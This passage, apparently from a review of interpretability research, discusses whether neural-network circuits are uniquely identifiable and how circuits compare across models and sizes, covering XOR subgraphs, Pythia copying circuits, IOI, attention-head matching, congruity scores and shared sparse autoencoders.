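Small networks allow an exhaustive search for circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then ran every possible subgraph on its own. They found 85 that always gave the right answer. They did not require these circuits to be minimal, so some of the 85 may differ only by an unnecessary edge.

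Méloux and colleagues then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning a logic gate to every neuron. This can have several solutions because the same neuron can act as different gates. For example, $h_1$ has a value of 0, 1 or 2, so it acts as OR if the cut-off between "off" and "on" is 0.5, and as AND if the cut-off is 1.5. An interpretation is valid if the outputs of the gates feeding a neuron always determine the output of that neuron's gate. In the circuit made of $h_1$ and $h_2$, only OR works for $h_1$. If both units were AND gates, they would be off both with no inputs on and with one input on, but the circuit's output differs between those cases. In the circuit with all three units, $h_1$ and $h_3$ can each be OR or AND, as long as they are not both AND. The researchers found an average of 536 valid interpretations per circuit across their 85 circuits.

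Starting from the algorithm did not produce a unique answer either. Researchers took two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and looked for neurons that matched each gate, meaning that changing the neurons had the same effect as changing the gate. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search left out the densest subgraphs. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity.

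In these experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation needs to be unique, since it may be good enough if it predicts what the network does and lets people control it. They studied tiny networks that are very different from transformers, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

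### Copying rare and common words

Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their main task is simple copying. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five words again, after which the model has to produce the target word. For the corrupted prompt, they replaced the repeated five words with other random words, which removes the clue to what comes next.

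They kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the models' training text. Each band contained 703 lower-case words and the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition, the control, drew on all four bands in proportion to each word's frequency. For each condition, they made three independent sets of prompts, or draws, and ran ACDC on each draw in all five models, which gave 75 circuits.

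These were good circuits by the usual tests. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, each circuit recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Removing a circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to less than 0.5% in the others.

The table compares the edges of different circuits using the Jaccard index. The last column shows a circuit's accuracy on prompts from another draw of the same band, relative to its accuracy on its own draw.

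| Model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Accuracy on another draw ÷ accuracy on own draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.990 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.998 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.999 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 1.004 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 1.017 |

Circuits from the same band overlap slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference is statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, rare words also give larger circuits. A researcher who compared only the edges could conclude that the models copy rare and common words with different circuits.

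However, most of the variation is unrelated to word frequency. In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits for the same frequency band have an overlap of only 0.385, although only the sample of prompts differs. Each circuit still works as well on the other's prompts as on its own.

### What the circuits have in common

To find out what the differing edges do, Makou and colleagues counted how many of the five conditions each edge appeared in. Edges found in all five form the "universal core", and edges found in only one are "band-specific". The team then added each band's specific edges to the core and measured the gain in accuracy. For example, if the edges specific to rare words did something special for those words, adding them should improve accuracy much more on rare words than on common ones.

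| Model | Core alone, as share of full circuit's accuracy | Gain on the edges' own band (points) | Gain on other bands (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 71% | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-160m | 67% | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410m | 53% | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1b | 45% | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 14% | 75.6 | 73.3 |

The band-specific edges helped every band almost equally. They do contribute something, since an equal number of random edges added only 1–3 points, but they achieved nothing by themselves. Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization", meaning that the circuits look specialised but have the same function.

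The added edges still help their own band slightly more than other bands, by about 2 or 3 points, and the difference is statistically significant in all five models. The researchers attribute it to their method of ablation, because it disappears when they replace the missing messages with zeros. This disappearance is weak evidence in the three largest models, because with zeros the added edges gained less than half a point on any band, which leaves almost nothing to compare. With average activations, the own-band advantage in those models was about 5 to 7 points. It was not statistically significant, but a modest degree of real specialisation remains possible.

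The universal core defines what the circuits share too strictly, as its 14% in Pythia-1.4b shows. A majority core, made up of the edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions, works much better. In the four larger models, it closed at least 99% of the gap between the universal core and the full circuit.

Previous-token heads and induction heads are concentrated in the universal core, which in Pythia-1b contains every head that the researchers labelled an induction head. They also found stronger K-composition in the weights between these two kinds of head than for other heads in the same layers. The part that the 75 circuits share is therefore the standard copying mechanism.

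Makou and colleagues also used interchange interventions, a form of activation patching between prompts with different answers. They copied the residual stream at the last position of a prompt in one band into a prompt from another band. If the model then outputs the first prompt's target, the two bands represent the answer in compatible ways. At the best layer, this happened at least 94% of the time in the four larger models, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within one band. But in three of the five models, the best layer was the last or nearly the last, where the residual stream may already contain the finished answer. A swap there would succeed however the model had worked out the answer.

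The models did reach their predictions later for rare words (78–90% of the way through the layers) than for common words (61–72%). The researchers could not explain the delay.

Results were similar on a second task, in which the models had to choose between "is" and "are" after a subject and a misleading noun of the opposite number. Band-specific edges again helped other bands nearly as much as their own (94–99% of the gain), and the majority core recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy. But the circuits for rare words were no longer consistently larger, so that difference seems specific to the copying task.

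### A case with two real mechanisms

The tests might have missed real specialisation, so Makou and colleagues built a task that requires it. A token at the start of the prompt determines which of two rules the model should use. Under the first rule, the model finds an earlier copy of the last token and outputs the token that followed it. Under the second, it ignores the rest of the prompt and looks up the answer in a fixed table memorised in training.

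They trained ten four-layer transformers on this task, and seven learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised table, while ablating the MLP blocks did the reverse. The researchers therefore knew before they searched for any circuits that the two rules depended on different parts of these six models.

ACDC and the transfer tests gave a very different result from that for word frequency. Repeated circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789, but circuits for different rules overlapped by only 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. When a circuit for one rule was tested on the other, the model ranked the right rule's answer above the wrong rule's only 58% of the time. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

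This control shows that the method can detect two circuits that compute different things. To use the method as evidence for a single mechanism, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* would also have to show that it can detect two ways of computing the same thing. The previous section described two kinds of induction head, one that relies on a previous-token head and one that works from positions. Both kinds could copy rare and common words alike, so a circuit of either kind would pass the other's transfer test perfectly. The shared core, in which previous-token heads feed induction heads, is better evidence for a single mechanism.

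The researchers acknowledge other limits. They studied one family of models and two simple tasks, and mostly used ACDC. A check with EAP-IG, which selected rather different edges, also found little advantage for a circuit's own band (4.6 points at most). Their circuits merge all token positions, so two bands that use an edge at different positions would seem to share it. The analysis would also miss specialised features inside a head or MLP block. The researchers made only three draws per condition, though the 75 main circuits already took about 736 GPU hours.

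### Testing heads or testing edges

When researchers test a circuit, they have to decide what to do with edges that leave its nodes but are not part of it. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges that the search selected. Source-level evaluation keeps every edge that leaves a selected node. In symbols, if $C$ is the set of selected edges and $V_C$ the set of nodes with at least one selected outgoing edge, the two tests leave an edge from $u$ to $v$ intact when

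$$\text{edge-level: } (u,v) \in C \qquad\qquad \text{source-level: } u \in V_C$$

The second condition, source-level evaluation, keeps far more edges. Pythia-1.4b has 24 layers, each with 16 heads and an MLP block. A head in the first layer therefore sends an edge to each of the 17 nodes in each of the 23 later layers and one to the output, or 392 in all. If ACDC selects only one of these edges, source-level evaluation keeps all 392.

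Makou and colleagues tested the universal core at edge level, keeping only its own edges, and at source level, keeping all the outgoing edges of its nodes. In Pythia-70m, its accuracy was 22 percentage points higher at source level. In Pythia-1.4b, it rose from about 12% to about 97%, which is higher than the 88% that the full ACDC circuits averaged at edge level.

Many published circuits specify heads but not the connections between them, so the usual test leaves all those connections in place. A high score then shows that the heads are enough when every connection between them is intact. It doesn't show that the researchers have identified the right connections, or that the heads need only a few of them. Similarly, the two tasks that Merullo and colleagues studied shared most of their important heads, but the circuits could share far fewer connections.

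The universal core is deliberately incomplete, so the 85-point gap doesn't indicate the typical error in a published circuit. The more generous test also doesn't always give the higher score. For the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, Miller and colleagues found that cutting individual edges gave higher scores than ablating whole nodes. Extra connections can carry harmful signals as well as useful ones.

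### The same heads with different signals

Circuits can also differ even when they have the same components. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* examines this for IOI by tracing why each head attends where it does. For every strong attention link, the method looks for a small set of signals whose removal would make the link weak. A signal is what one earlier component writes along one direction that the head reads. Two circuits count as similar only if they share these signals, a stricter condition than sharing heads or edges.

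The prompts came in 15 wordings and two name orders. The answer is the first name in "Mary and John … John gave" and the second in "John and Mary … John gave". In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups based on name order, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160m, they formed many smaller groups based on wording.

The two groups in GPT-2 small share many signals, but one of the name mover heads, head 9 in layer 9, receives very different signals in each. When the answer is the second name, four earlier heads mark it with a signal that an automatic labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair". The name mover attends to the marked name and copies it. When the answer is the first name, this signal can't identify it, and the head relies on more general cues about repetition and sentence structure.

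This looks like one circuit with a name mover at the end if we define circuits by their heads, but it is at least two if we define them by their signals. The researchers found a similar pattern in a multilingual model, which used the same components for IOI in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, although some of the signals were specific to a language.

These findings have their own weaknesses. A language model wrote and judged the descriptions of the signals, so the researchers call them suggestive. The method can't identify what caused an MLP block to produce a signal. Nobody tested whether the circuit for one name order would work on the other, so it is unclear how much the difference in signals affects what the circuits can do.

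Li and Subramani's study shows that the number of circuits found for a task depends strongly on which parts of the network the circuits are made of. They extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task. As the previous section reported, circuits made of heads and MLP blocks are consistent within a task but not specific to it, while circuits made of neurons are specific but not consistent. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of learned features were about as specific to their tasks as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

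Addition was a partial exception. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components in the addition circuit that were not also in the circuit it was being compared with, accuracy fell by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining tasks, ablating the components unique to a task's circuit hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. So even whole heads and MLP blocks can sometimes isolate a task, though this seems to be rare.

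### Too strict a definition or too noisy a search?

Researchers keep finding different edges for the same task, and there are two possible explanations. An exact list of edges may be too strict a definition of a circuit, because a network can have many equally good lists. Or there may be one right list that present methods are too noisy to find. More prompts and better approximations should reduce noise, but no amount of data would help if the problem is the definition. Méloux and colleagues draw much the same distinction in their work on resampled prompts, and say their results fit both explanations.

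Noise accounts for a good part of the variation. Makou and colleagues found that only 1–2% of band-specific edges appeared in all three draws, compared with 57–82% of the edges in the universal core. When they ranked the edges by a separate measure of importance, 59–84% of the band-specific edges, depending on the model, ranked too low to be included in a circuit of the same size. Many were therefore borderline edges that ACDC might keep on one run and drop on the next.

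Circuits found by different methods differ even more than circuits from repeated runs. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which estimates the same effects but changes how the gradient passes through the network. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the list of components more than the choice of task did.

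A greedy search, which tries removing one edge at a time, can also keep edges that the circuit doesn't need. Suppose that one edge raises the output by 2 and another lowers it by 2. Removing either alone changes the output, so the search keeps both, although removing the pair would change nothing. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* calls a circuit "locally minimal" if no single part can be removed, and points out that such a circuit may still contain parts that could be removed together.

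But better searches would not remove all the variation. The exhaustive search of the XOR networks involved no sampling and still found many circuits. In the example at the start of this section, there is no basis for choosing $h_1$ over $h_3$, even with a perfect search.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that language models can have more than one circuit for a task. After finding one subgraph that solves IOI in GPT-2 small, the researchers searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two subgraphs, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each chose the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. They shared only 96 edges, while random sets of those sizes would share about 46. The researchers also found a subgraph of just three edges, and they could still find other good subgraphs after excluding any one of those edges.

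They conclude that several mechanisms operate side by side in the normal model, but one of their results makes this doubtful. When they removed the first subgraph and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, although 1,193 of the second subgraph's 1,289 edges were still in place. Either the 96 edges the two subgraphs share are essential, or the second subgraph works only when the rest of the network is removed. In the second case, the search may have assembled a working circuit from parts that do not operate that way in the intact model. It had a lot of freedom to do so, because it could switch more than 32,000 edges on or off.

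The Pythia results are also evidence against fully separate routes. Removing any one of the 75 circuits destroyed the copying behaviour almost completely, even though most of the model's edges remained. This resembles the small network with two copies of $h_1$, where the alternatives differ in one part but both depend on $h_2$. Makou and colleagues say their evidence supports both noise and the existence of several equally good subgraphs. Researchers would need to ablate several circuits in a targeted way to show that a model has independent pathways, and they have not yet done so.

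Defining a circuit as an exact list of edges is therefore too strict, and noise in the search adds further differences between the lists. Repeating the search and keeping the edges that recur removes much of the noise. Repetition doesn't show which of several interchangeable edges belongs in the circuit, so the definition has to allow for alternatives, for example by requiring at least one of several connections. In the small network, the circuit would be "$h_2$ together with at least one unit that counts the inputs", which covers all three working subgraphs and excludes the ones that fail.

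## When are circuits in two networks the same circuit?

Two searches of one network use the same names for its parts, but in two different networks, "head 5 in layer 2" can refer to heads that have nothing in common. The order of heads in a layer has no effect because a transformer adds up their outputs. Swapping two heads in one layer of GPT-2 small, along with their weights, would leave the model's function unchanged. Each layer's 12 heads have 12!, or about 479 million, possible orders.

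Training starts from random weights, so chance determines which head takes on which role. As Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, even two models with the same architecture and training data give no reason to expect a particular head number to have the same function in both. This makes a direct comparison of edge lists meaningless. Suppose two small models contain the same induction circuit:

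| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | Layer 1, head 3 | Layer 1, head 7 |
| Induction head | Layer 2, head 5 | Layer 2, head 2 |
| Edge, by number | 1.3 → keys of 2.5 | 1.7 → keys of 2.2 |
| Edge, by role | Previous-token head → keys of induction head | Previous-token head → keys of induction head |

The numbered lists have no edge in common, so their Jaccard index is 0, while the lists written by role are identical. Layer numbers have some meaning because information only moves forward through the layers, but models of different sizes have different numbers of layers and heads. Pythia-160m has 12 layers and Pythia-1b has 16. Layer 6 of the smaller model might correspond to layer 6 of the larger one, or to layer 8, which is at the same relative depth. Researchers therefore have to decide which parts correspond before they compare the connections between them.

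### Matching heads by their attention

One way to match heads is to compare where they look. Attention patterns are convenient for this because the rows and columns of an attention matrix stand for tokens, which mean the same thing in both models if they split text in the same way. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, use this method on models that differ only in their random starting weights. They run both models on a fixed set of prompts $P$ and score each head $h$ in the first model by

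$$\max_{h'} \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \cos\big(A_h(p),\, A'_{h'}(p)\big)$$

where $A_h(p)$ is the head's attention matrix on prompt $p$, written out as one long vector, and $h'$ runs over the heads in the same layer of the second model. The cosine is 1 if two heads divide their attention in the same way. In an eight-layer model, the best matches averaged 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. When Bali and colleagues let a head find its partner in any layer, most of the best matches still came from a similar depth, though the middle layers were less tidy.

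The method always returns a partner, even if no head in the second model has the same function. Two heads in the first model can also share one partner in the second. Because the score covers only attention, it can match heads that copy different information.

### Analogous features and the same weights between them

In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed a stricter standard for showing that a circuit is universal. Researchers would first find analogous features in several layers of several models, then show that the same pattern of weights connects those features in each model.

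The small XOR network from earlier sections shows why both steps matter. Its unit $h_1$ counts how many inputs are on, $h_2$ responds only when both are, and the output is $h_1 - 2h_2$. Suppose a second network has its two units in the opposite order and on a different scale:

$$g_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad g_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + 2x_2)$$

| Inputs on | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $g_1$ | $g_2$ |
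|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Over the four possible inputs, $h_1$ has a correlation of 1 with $g_2$, and $h_2$ has a correlation of 1 with $g_1$, so correlation identifies the right matches. But $h_1$ also has a correlation of 0.82 with $g_1$, although one counts the inputs and the other detects a pair. In a real network, where no match is perfect, a researcher could easily accept a correlation of 0.82 as a match. Olah and colleagues illustrate this problem with a neuron that detects fur and one that detects dogs' bodies, which would often be active together even though they are importantly different features.

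After matching the units, one can compare the weights. If the second network's output is $-2g_1 + 0.5g_2$, the circuits are the same, because $g_2$ is twice as large as $h_1$ and so a weight of 0.5 on $g_2$ has the same effect as a weight of 1 on $h_1$. If the output were $-g_1 + 0.5g_2$ instead, the units would still match but the weights would not, and the network would compute OR.

Olah and colleagues called their own evidence for universality anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors in four types of vision network (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), along with neurons that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture. Some low-level features also appeared in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. These observations support only the first step. They suspected universality was likely true, but said further work was needed to show whether these simple features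 were typical.

In language models, researchers often treat an attention pattern as the equivalent of a feature. Olsson and colleagues note that finding heads with the same attention pattern in many models is similar to finding the same feature, but not quite the same. They argue that their analysis of the QK and OV circuits extends this finding, for induction heads, from attention patterns to the circuits themselves. But their direct evidence from weights came from small models without MLP blocks, so for the larger models the claim that the circuits are the same rests mostly on attention and copying scores.

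### Five kinds of correspondence

Trott argues that two circuits can be alike in some ways and different in others, and lists five kinds of correspondence. The table shows how each applies to the induction circuit.

| Correspondence | What the circuits have in common | Induction circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The parts meet the same functional criteria | Heads that pass the tests for induction appear in models of many sizes |
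| Developmental | They form at a similar point in training | They follow similar paths in training; several kinds of specialised circuit start to form after 2 to 10 billion tokens |
| Positional | They sit at a similar depth, counted in layers or as a fraction of the whole | They tend to sit at similar relative depths |
| Relational | They interact with other parts in the same way | A previous-token head feeds the induction head |
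| Configurational | They occupy a similar region, or form a similar structure, in the space of weights or activations | Apparently untested |

The "untested" entry comes from Trott's plain-language account, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, which says the other four have been studied for induction heads.

Only relational correspondence directly concerns wiring. Configurational correspondence could also include it, since the weights contain the strength and sign of every connection, but Trott does not specify what a similar region of weight-space would be. The functional, developmental and positional comparisons do not cover which parts feed into which.

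Even the relational kind can be weaker than what Olah and colleagues asked for. One of Trott's examples is a claim that heads with one function always appear in the layer right after heads with another. This describes only their order, and the later heads might not read anything from the earlier ones. Trott also says that induction heads share their relational structure by definition, but this is true only if they are defined by their wiring. Researchers who choose heads by their scores may include some that use positions and need no previous-token head, so they would have to test for the connection in each model.

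Trott concedes that functional correspondence is probably the only kind strictly necessary to call two circuits the same. He compares this to evolution, where different organisms often perform the same function in different ways. He thinks the other kinds of correspondence add confidence and help describe how circuits differ. Whether functional correspondence is enough depends on what one wants to carry over to the new model. Predicting the effect of an ablation, for example, still requires knowing the wiring.

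### Previous-token heads in 36 models

Trott tried out the framework on previous-token heads, chosen because they are simple and likely to appear even in tiny models. The study used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, each trained nine times from different random seeds. Trott examined every model at 16 points in training, most of them within the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps. At each point, the model read ten English stories, and each head received a score for every sentence:

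$$\frac{a_{2,1} + a_{3,2} + \dots + a_{n,n-1}}{n-1}$$

Here $a_{i,j}$ is the head's attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$, and the sentence has $n$ tokens. The first token is left out because nothing comes before it. A score of 0.8 means the head gives 80% of its attention, on average, to the previous token.

The timing was very similar across models. The highest score in each model began to rise sharply around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. The average correlation was 0.99 between curves for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 between curves for models of different sizes. These correlations slightly overstate the similarity in timing, because curves that all start low, rise once and stay high will correlate even if their timing differs somewhat. But a single curve fitted to all 36 models also explained 95% of the variation. The larger models developed the heads slightly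 earlier and faster, and their best heads reached higher scores.

The position of previous-token heads was less consistent. In the six-layer Pythia-14m, the strongest ones formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Positions also differed across model sizes, even when Trott measured depth as a fraction of the model's total depth, although the scores tended somewhat to peak in the middle layers. When Trott switched to a score that compares attention to the previous token with attention to the current one, the positional results changed but the timing results did not.

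Other circuits can vary much more in position between models. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that write code, found the circuitry for code structure in early layers of a DeepSeek model and in late layers of a Qwen model. Searching at the same relative depth in both models would therefore miss it in one.

Trott's experiment measured only attention, as he says, so it doesn't show how the heads affect the model's output. Xu found by ablation that heads with the same attention pattern can be important to a task in one model and unimportant in another. Previous-token heads are also only half of the induction circuit, so finding them at the same point in training in two models doesn't show that an induction head reads from them in either.

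### Comparing algorithms without naming them

All of these comparisons require a researcher to know what to look for. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what that algorithm is. They start from the principle that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

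Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva sample some:

1. For each model, find parts that don't affect its performance on the task. These lie outside its circuit.
2. Make variants of each model by altering those parts. The circuit stays the same, so each variant should still use the original algorithm.
3. Run all the variants on the same inputs and record their representations, which are the vectors of activations inside the network.
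4. Take two variants of the first model and one of the second. Check whether the first variant's representations are closer to those of its sibling or to those of the other model.
5. Repeat this many times, with each model taking both roles.

"Closer" means that a linear map can convert each set of representations into the other with less error. The two models can have different numbers of heads and vectors of different lengths, because the linear map specifies how their representations correspond.

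If both models use the same algorithm, the sibling should be closer only about half the time. If they use different ones, it should nearly always be closer. When the sibling is at least as close in a share $q$ of the comparisons, the final score, called congruity, is

$$1 - |2q - 1|$$

It is 1 when $q$ is 0.5, meaning the representations do not distinguish the models, and 0 when the sibling is always closer.

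Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list and then check it, for example by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. Sun and Toneva compiled each program into a transformer, then trained 100 variants of it with 2 to 6 layers and 2 to 8 heads per layer. The training method makes each variant keep the program's internal steps. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so they could hardly be told apart by their outputs.

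They then applied congruity to indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. For each model, they made ten variants by replacing the outputs of heads outside its known IOI circuit with outputs from a sentence in which the names were swapped. They compared representations on 200 sentences. The table's last column converts each average score back into $q$, assuming the sibling was closer at least half the time.

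| Comparison | Average congruity | Sibling closer |
|---|---|---|
| Among the four sorting programs | 0.43 | 79% |
| Sorting programs with duplicate-finding programs | 0.01 | 99.5% |
| IOI, within one model family | 0.73 in one family, 0.92 in the other | 64% and 54% |
| IOI, GPT-2 with Pythia | 0.13 | 94% |

Networks built from the same program had high congruity, as expected. The intermediate score among the sorting programs suggests congruity can also detect partial similarity. On IOI, the result agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one that recurs across the Pythia models. Sun and Toneva conclude that a researcher could interpret how Pythia-160m performs IOI and apply that interpretation to Pythia-2.8b.

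The low score between families is harder to interpret. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in their training data and in how their layers are arranged, and either difference could change the representations even if the IOI algorithm were the same. Ruling this out would require a task that both families are known to solve in the same way, and the experiment had none. Sun and Toneva also compared two different tasks within GPT-2, labelling parts of speech and predicting the next token of ordinary text, and found a congruity of 0.48, much higher than the 0.13 for a single task in two families. The set-ups were not identical, but the comparison suggests that congruity partly measures whether two circuits come from similar models.

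The score also depends on how the researchers make the variants. If they barely change the model, the variants will be almost identical, and any other model will seem to use a different algorithm. Larger changes make the variants differ more, so another model is more likely to fall within their range. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the choice of changes determines the level of detail at which the method compares algorithms.

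They also prove that one has to choose a level of description. At the coarsest level, any network is a single box that turns inputs into outputs. If any level were allowed, all models that gave the same answers would therefore count as equivalent, and comparing them would reveal nothing about how they work. The same choice arises in deciding how much of a circuit's wiring to specify.

### Can similar representations stand in for the same wiring?

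Sun and Toneva prove two bounds that connect representations to algorithms. If $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between two models' representations and $d_{\text{interp}}$ the distance between their algorithms, then under certain assumptions

$$\frac{d_{\text{repr}} - s}{L + 1} \;\le\; d_{\text{interp}} \;\le\; \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + s'$$

Here $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure how much the implementations of each algorithm can differ from one another. $L$ is the most the representations can change for a given change in the circuit. The error terms $s$ and $s'$ include any difference between the models' outputs.

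Suppose both errors are 0, $L$ is 1, and $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are both 3. If the representation distance is 8, the distance between the algorithms is between 4 and 14, so they must differ. If the representation distance is 0, the distance between the algorithms is between 0 and 6, so they may be the same or quite different. Under these assumptions, a large difference in representations is good evidence that two models work differently, but a small difference is much weaker evidence that they work alike.

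Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, reach a related conclusion for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no non-linear steps. They prove that two such networks can have similar representations but different functions, or the same function but different representations. Three tiny networks illustrate both cases:

| Network | Hidden layer | Output weights | Output |
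|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1, 1 | $x_1 + x_2$ |
| B | $x_1 + x_2$ | 1 | $x_1 + x_2$ |
| C | $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1, −1 | $x_1 - x_2$ |

Networks A and C have identical hidden layers, but their outputs differ because the connections after those layers differ. Networks A and B have the same output, but no map can recover $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately from B's hidden layer.

Braun and colleagues also found that requiring networks to resist noise in their weights forces them towards the same representations, because it leaves them much less freedom in how they represent the task. Requiring good performance on new examples or resistance to noise in the inputs did not have this effect. So if two trained models have similar representations, they may share a practical advantage, such as resistance to weight noise, as well as computing the same function. Transformers are not linear, so it's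 unclear how far this result applies to them.

Comparing only models with the same outputs, as Sun and Toneva do, excludes pairs like A and C. But models with the same outputs can still be wired differently, because a transformer adds its heads' outputs together in the residual stream. Suppose two heads write to the same direction in the stream. In one model they contribute 2 and 1, and in the other 1 and 2. The total is 3 in both, so the representations after that layer are identical. But ablating the first head removes 2 in one model and 1 in the other. A researcher who applied the first model's circuit to the second would predict the wrong effect for this ablation.

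*Representation biases* (2025) adds the concern that researchers' methods may favour features that serve certain kinds of computation. Two models could then appear more alike than they are because the same features are easy to find in both. Similar representations can still help researchers decide which parts of two models to compare, but showing that the wiring is the same requires measuring the connections or intervening on them.

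### One dictionary for two models

Features would be a natural way to define the corresponding parts, but their numbering, like that of heads, is arbitrary when the sparse autoencoders are trained separately. Feature 512 in one model's dictionary has no particular relation to feature 512 in another's. Researchers can match the features after training, for example by correlation, or train one dictionary for both models.

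Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a joint dictionary for three vision models. Each model $i$ has its own encoder, which turns its activations $A^{(i)}$ into a list $Z$ of feature strengths, and its own decoder $D^{(i)}$, which turns that list back into activations. The list itself is common to all the models:

$$Z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W^{(i)}(A^{(i)} - b^{(i)})\big), \qquad \hat{A}^{(j)} = Z D^{(j)}$$

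The matrix $W^{(i)}$ and the vector $b^{(i)}$ belong to the encoder, and TopK keeps the $K$ strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Each training step picks one model at random, encodes its activations on a batch of images, and uses the result to reconstruct all three models' activations on the same images. Training reduces the total reconstruction error. If feature 512 is active when the first model processes an image of a curve, it has to help reconstruct the other two models' activations on that image, so feature 512 comes to mean the same thing in all three models.

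The resulting features ranged from colours and textures to whole objects, and the features the models shared most tended to be the most important for reconstructing their activations. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread had described a similar tool, the crosscoder, in 2024, partly to track features that persist through many layers. But the three-model dictionary covered only the final layer of each network, so it could show that the models shared features but not how the models computed them.

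In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (2026), Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues extended the idea from features to circuits. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of several later ones. They trained it across all the layers of two large vision models at once, then found the circuit each model uses to recognise a given class of image, such as rabbits.

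For each pair of models, the two circuits typically shared a few hundred features. These features alone gave 89–98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other features were available to both models, but only one model's circuit used them. The researchers attribute this to the models giving different weight to the same concepts.

They also transferred a class from one model to the other without further training of the second model. This is stronger evidence than the accuracy figures, since the transfer could succeed only if the second model could use what the first had learned. Joint training favors features that work for both models, so finding many shared features is partly to be expected.

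The accuracy figures show that the same features are sufficient in both models, but the models could still connect those features differently, and a cross-layer transcoder can hide the difference. Suppose one model detects fur, uses that to detect an animal's body, and uses the body to recognise a rabbit, while a second model goes directly from fur to rabbit. Because a transcoder feature can write to many later layers, the first model's fur feature can learn to supply the body detector's contribution as well. Both circuits would then show a direct link from fur to rabbit, although only the second model has one. Researchers could check by suppressing the fur feature in both original models and seeing whether the body detector's activity changes in each.

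## Do circuits found at one model size reappear at other sizes?

To compare models of different sizes, researchers match attention heads by role, because a head's number doesn't identify its counterpart in another model. In most studies, they check only whether the same types of head appear. In a few, they also test the algorithm by checking that heads of one type pass their results to heads of the next type. They rarely compare the wiring in detail, including the strength and sign of each connection.

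### Induction heads from 13 million to 13 billion parameters

In an early comparison, Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied 34 models, including six full-scale transformers that ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. In all six, attention heads that pass the behavioural test for induction formed early in training, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In a series of smaller models, such heads formed after 1 to 3 billion tokens. Ordinary one-layer models never developed them, because a head cannot use the output of another head in the same layer.

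During the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text. The researchers measured this with the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct token a low probability. Before the change, the loss was less than 0.15 nats (units of natural logarithm) lower at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Afterwards it was about 0.4 nats lower, which corresponds to the correct token being roughly 1.5 times as probable as at the 50th. This later difference was nearly the same for a two-layer model and for the model with 13 billion parameters.

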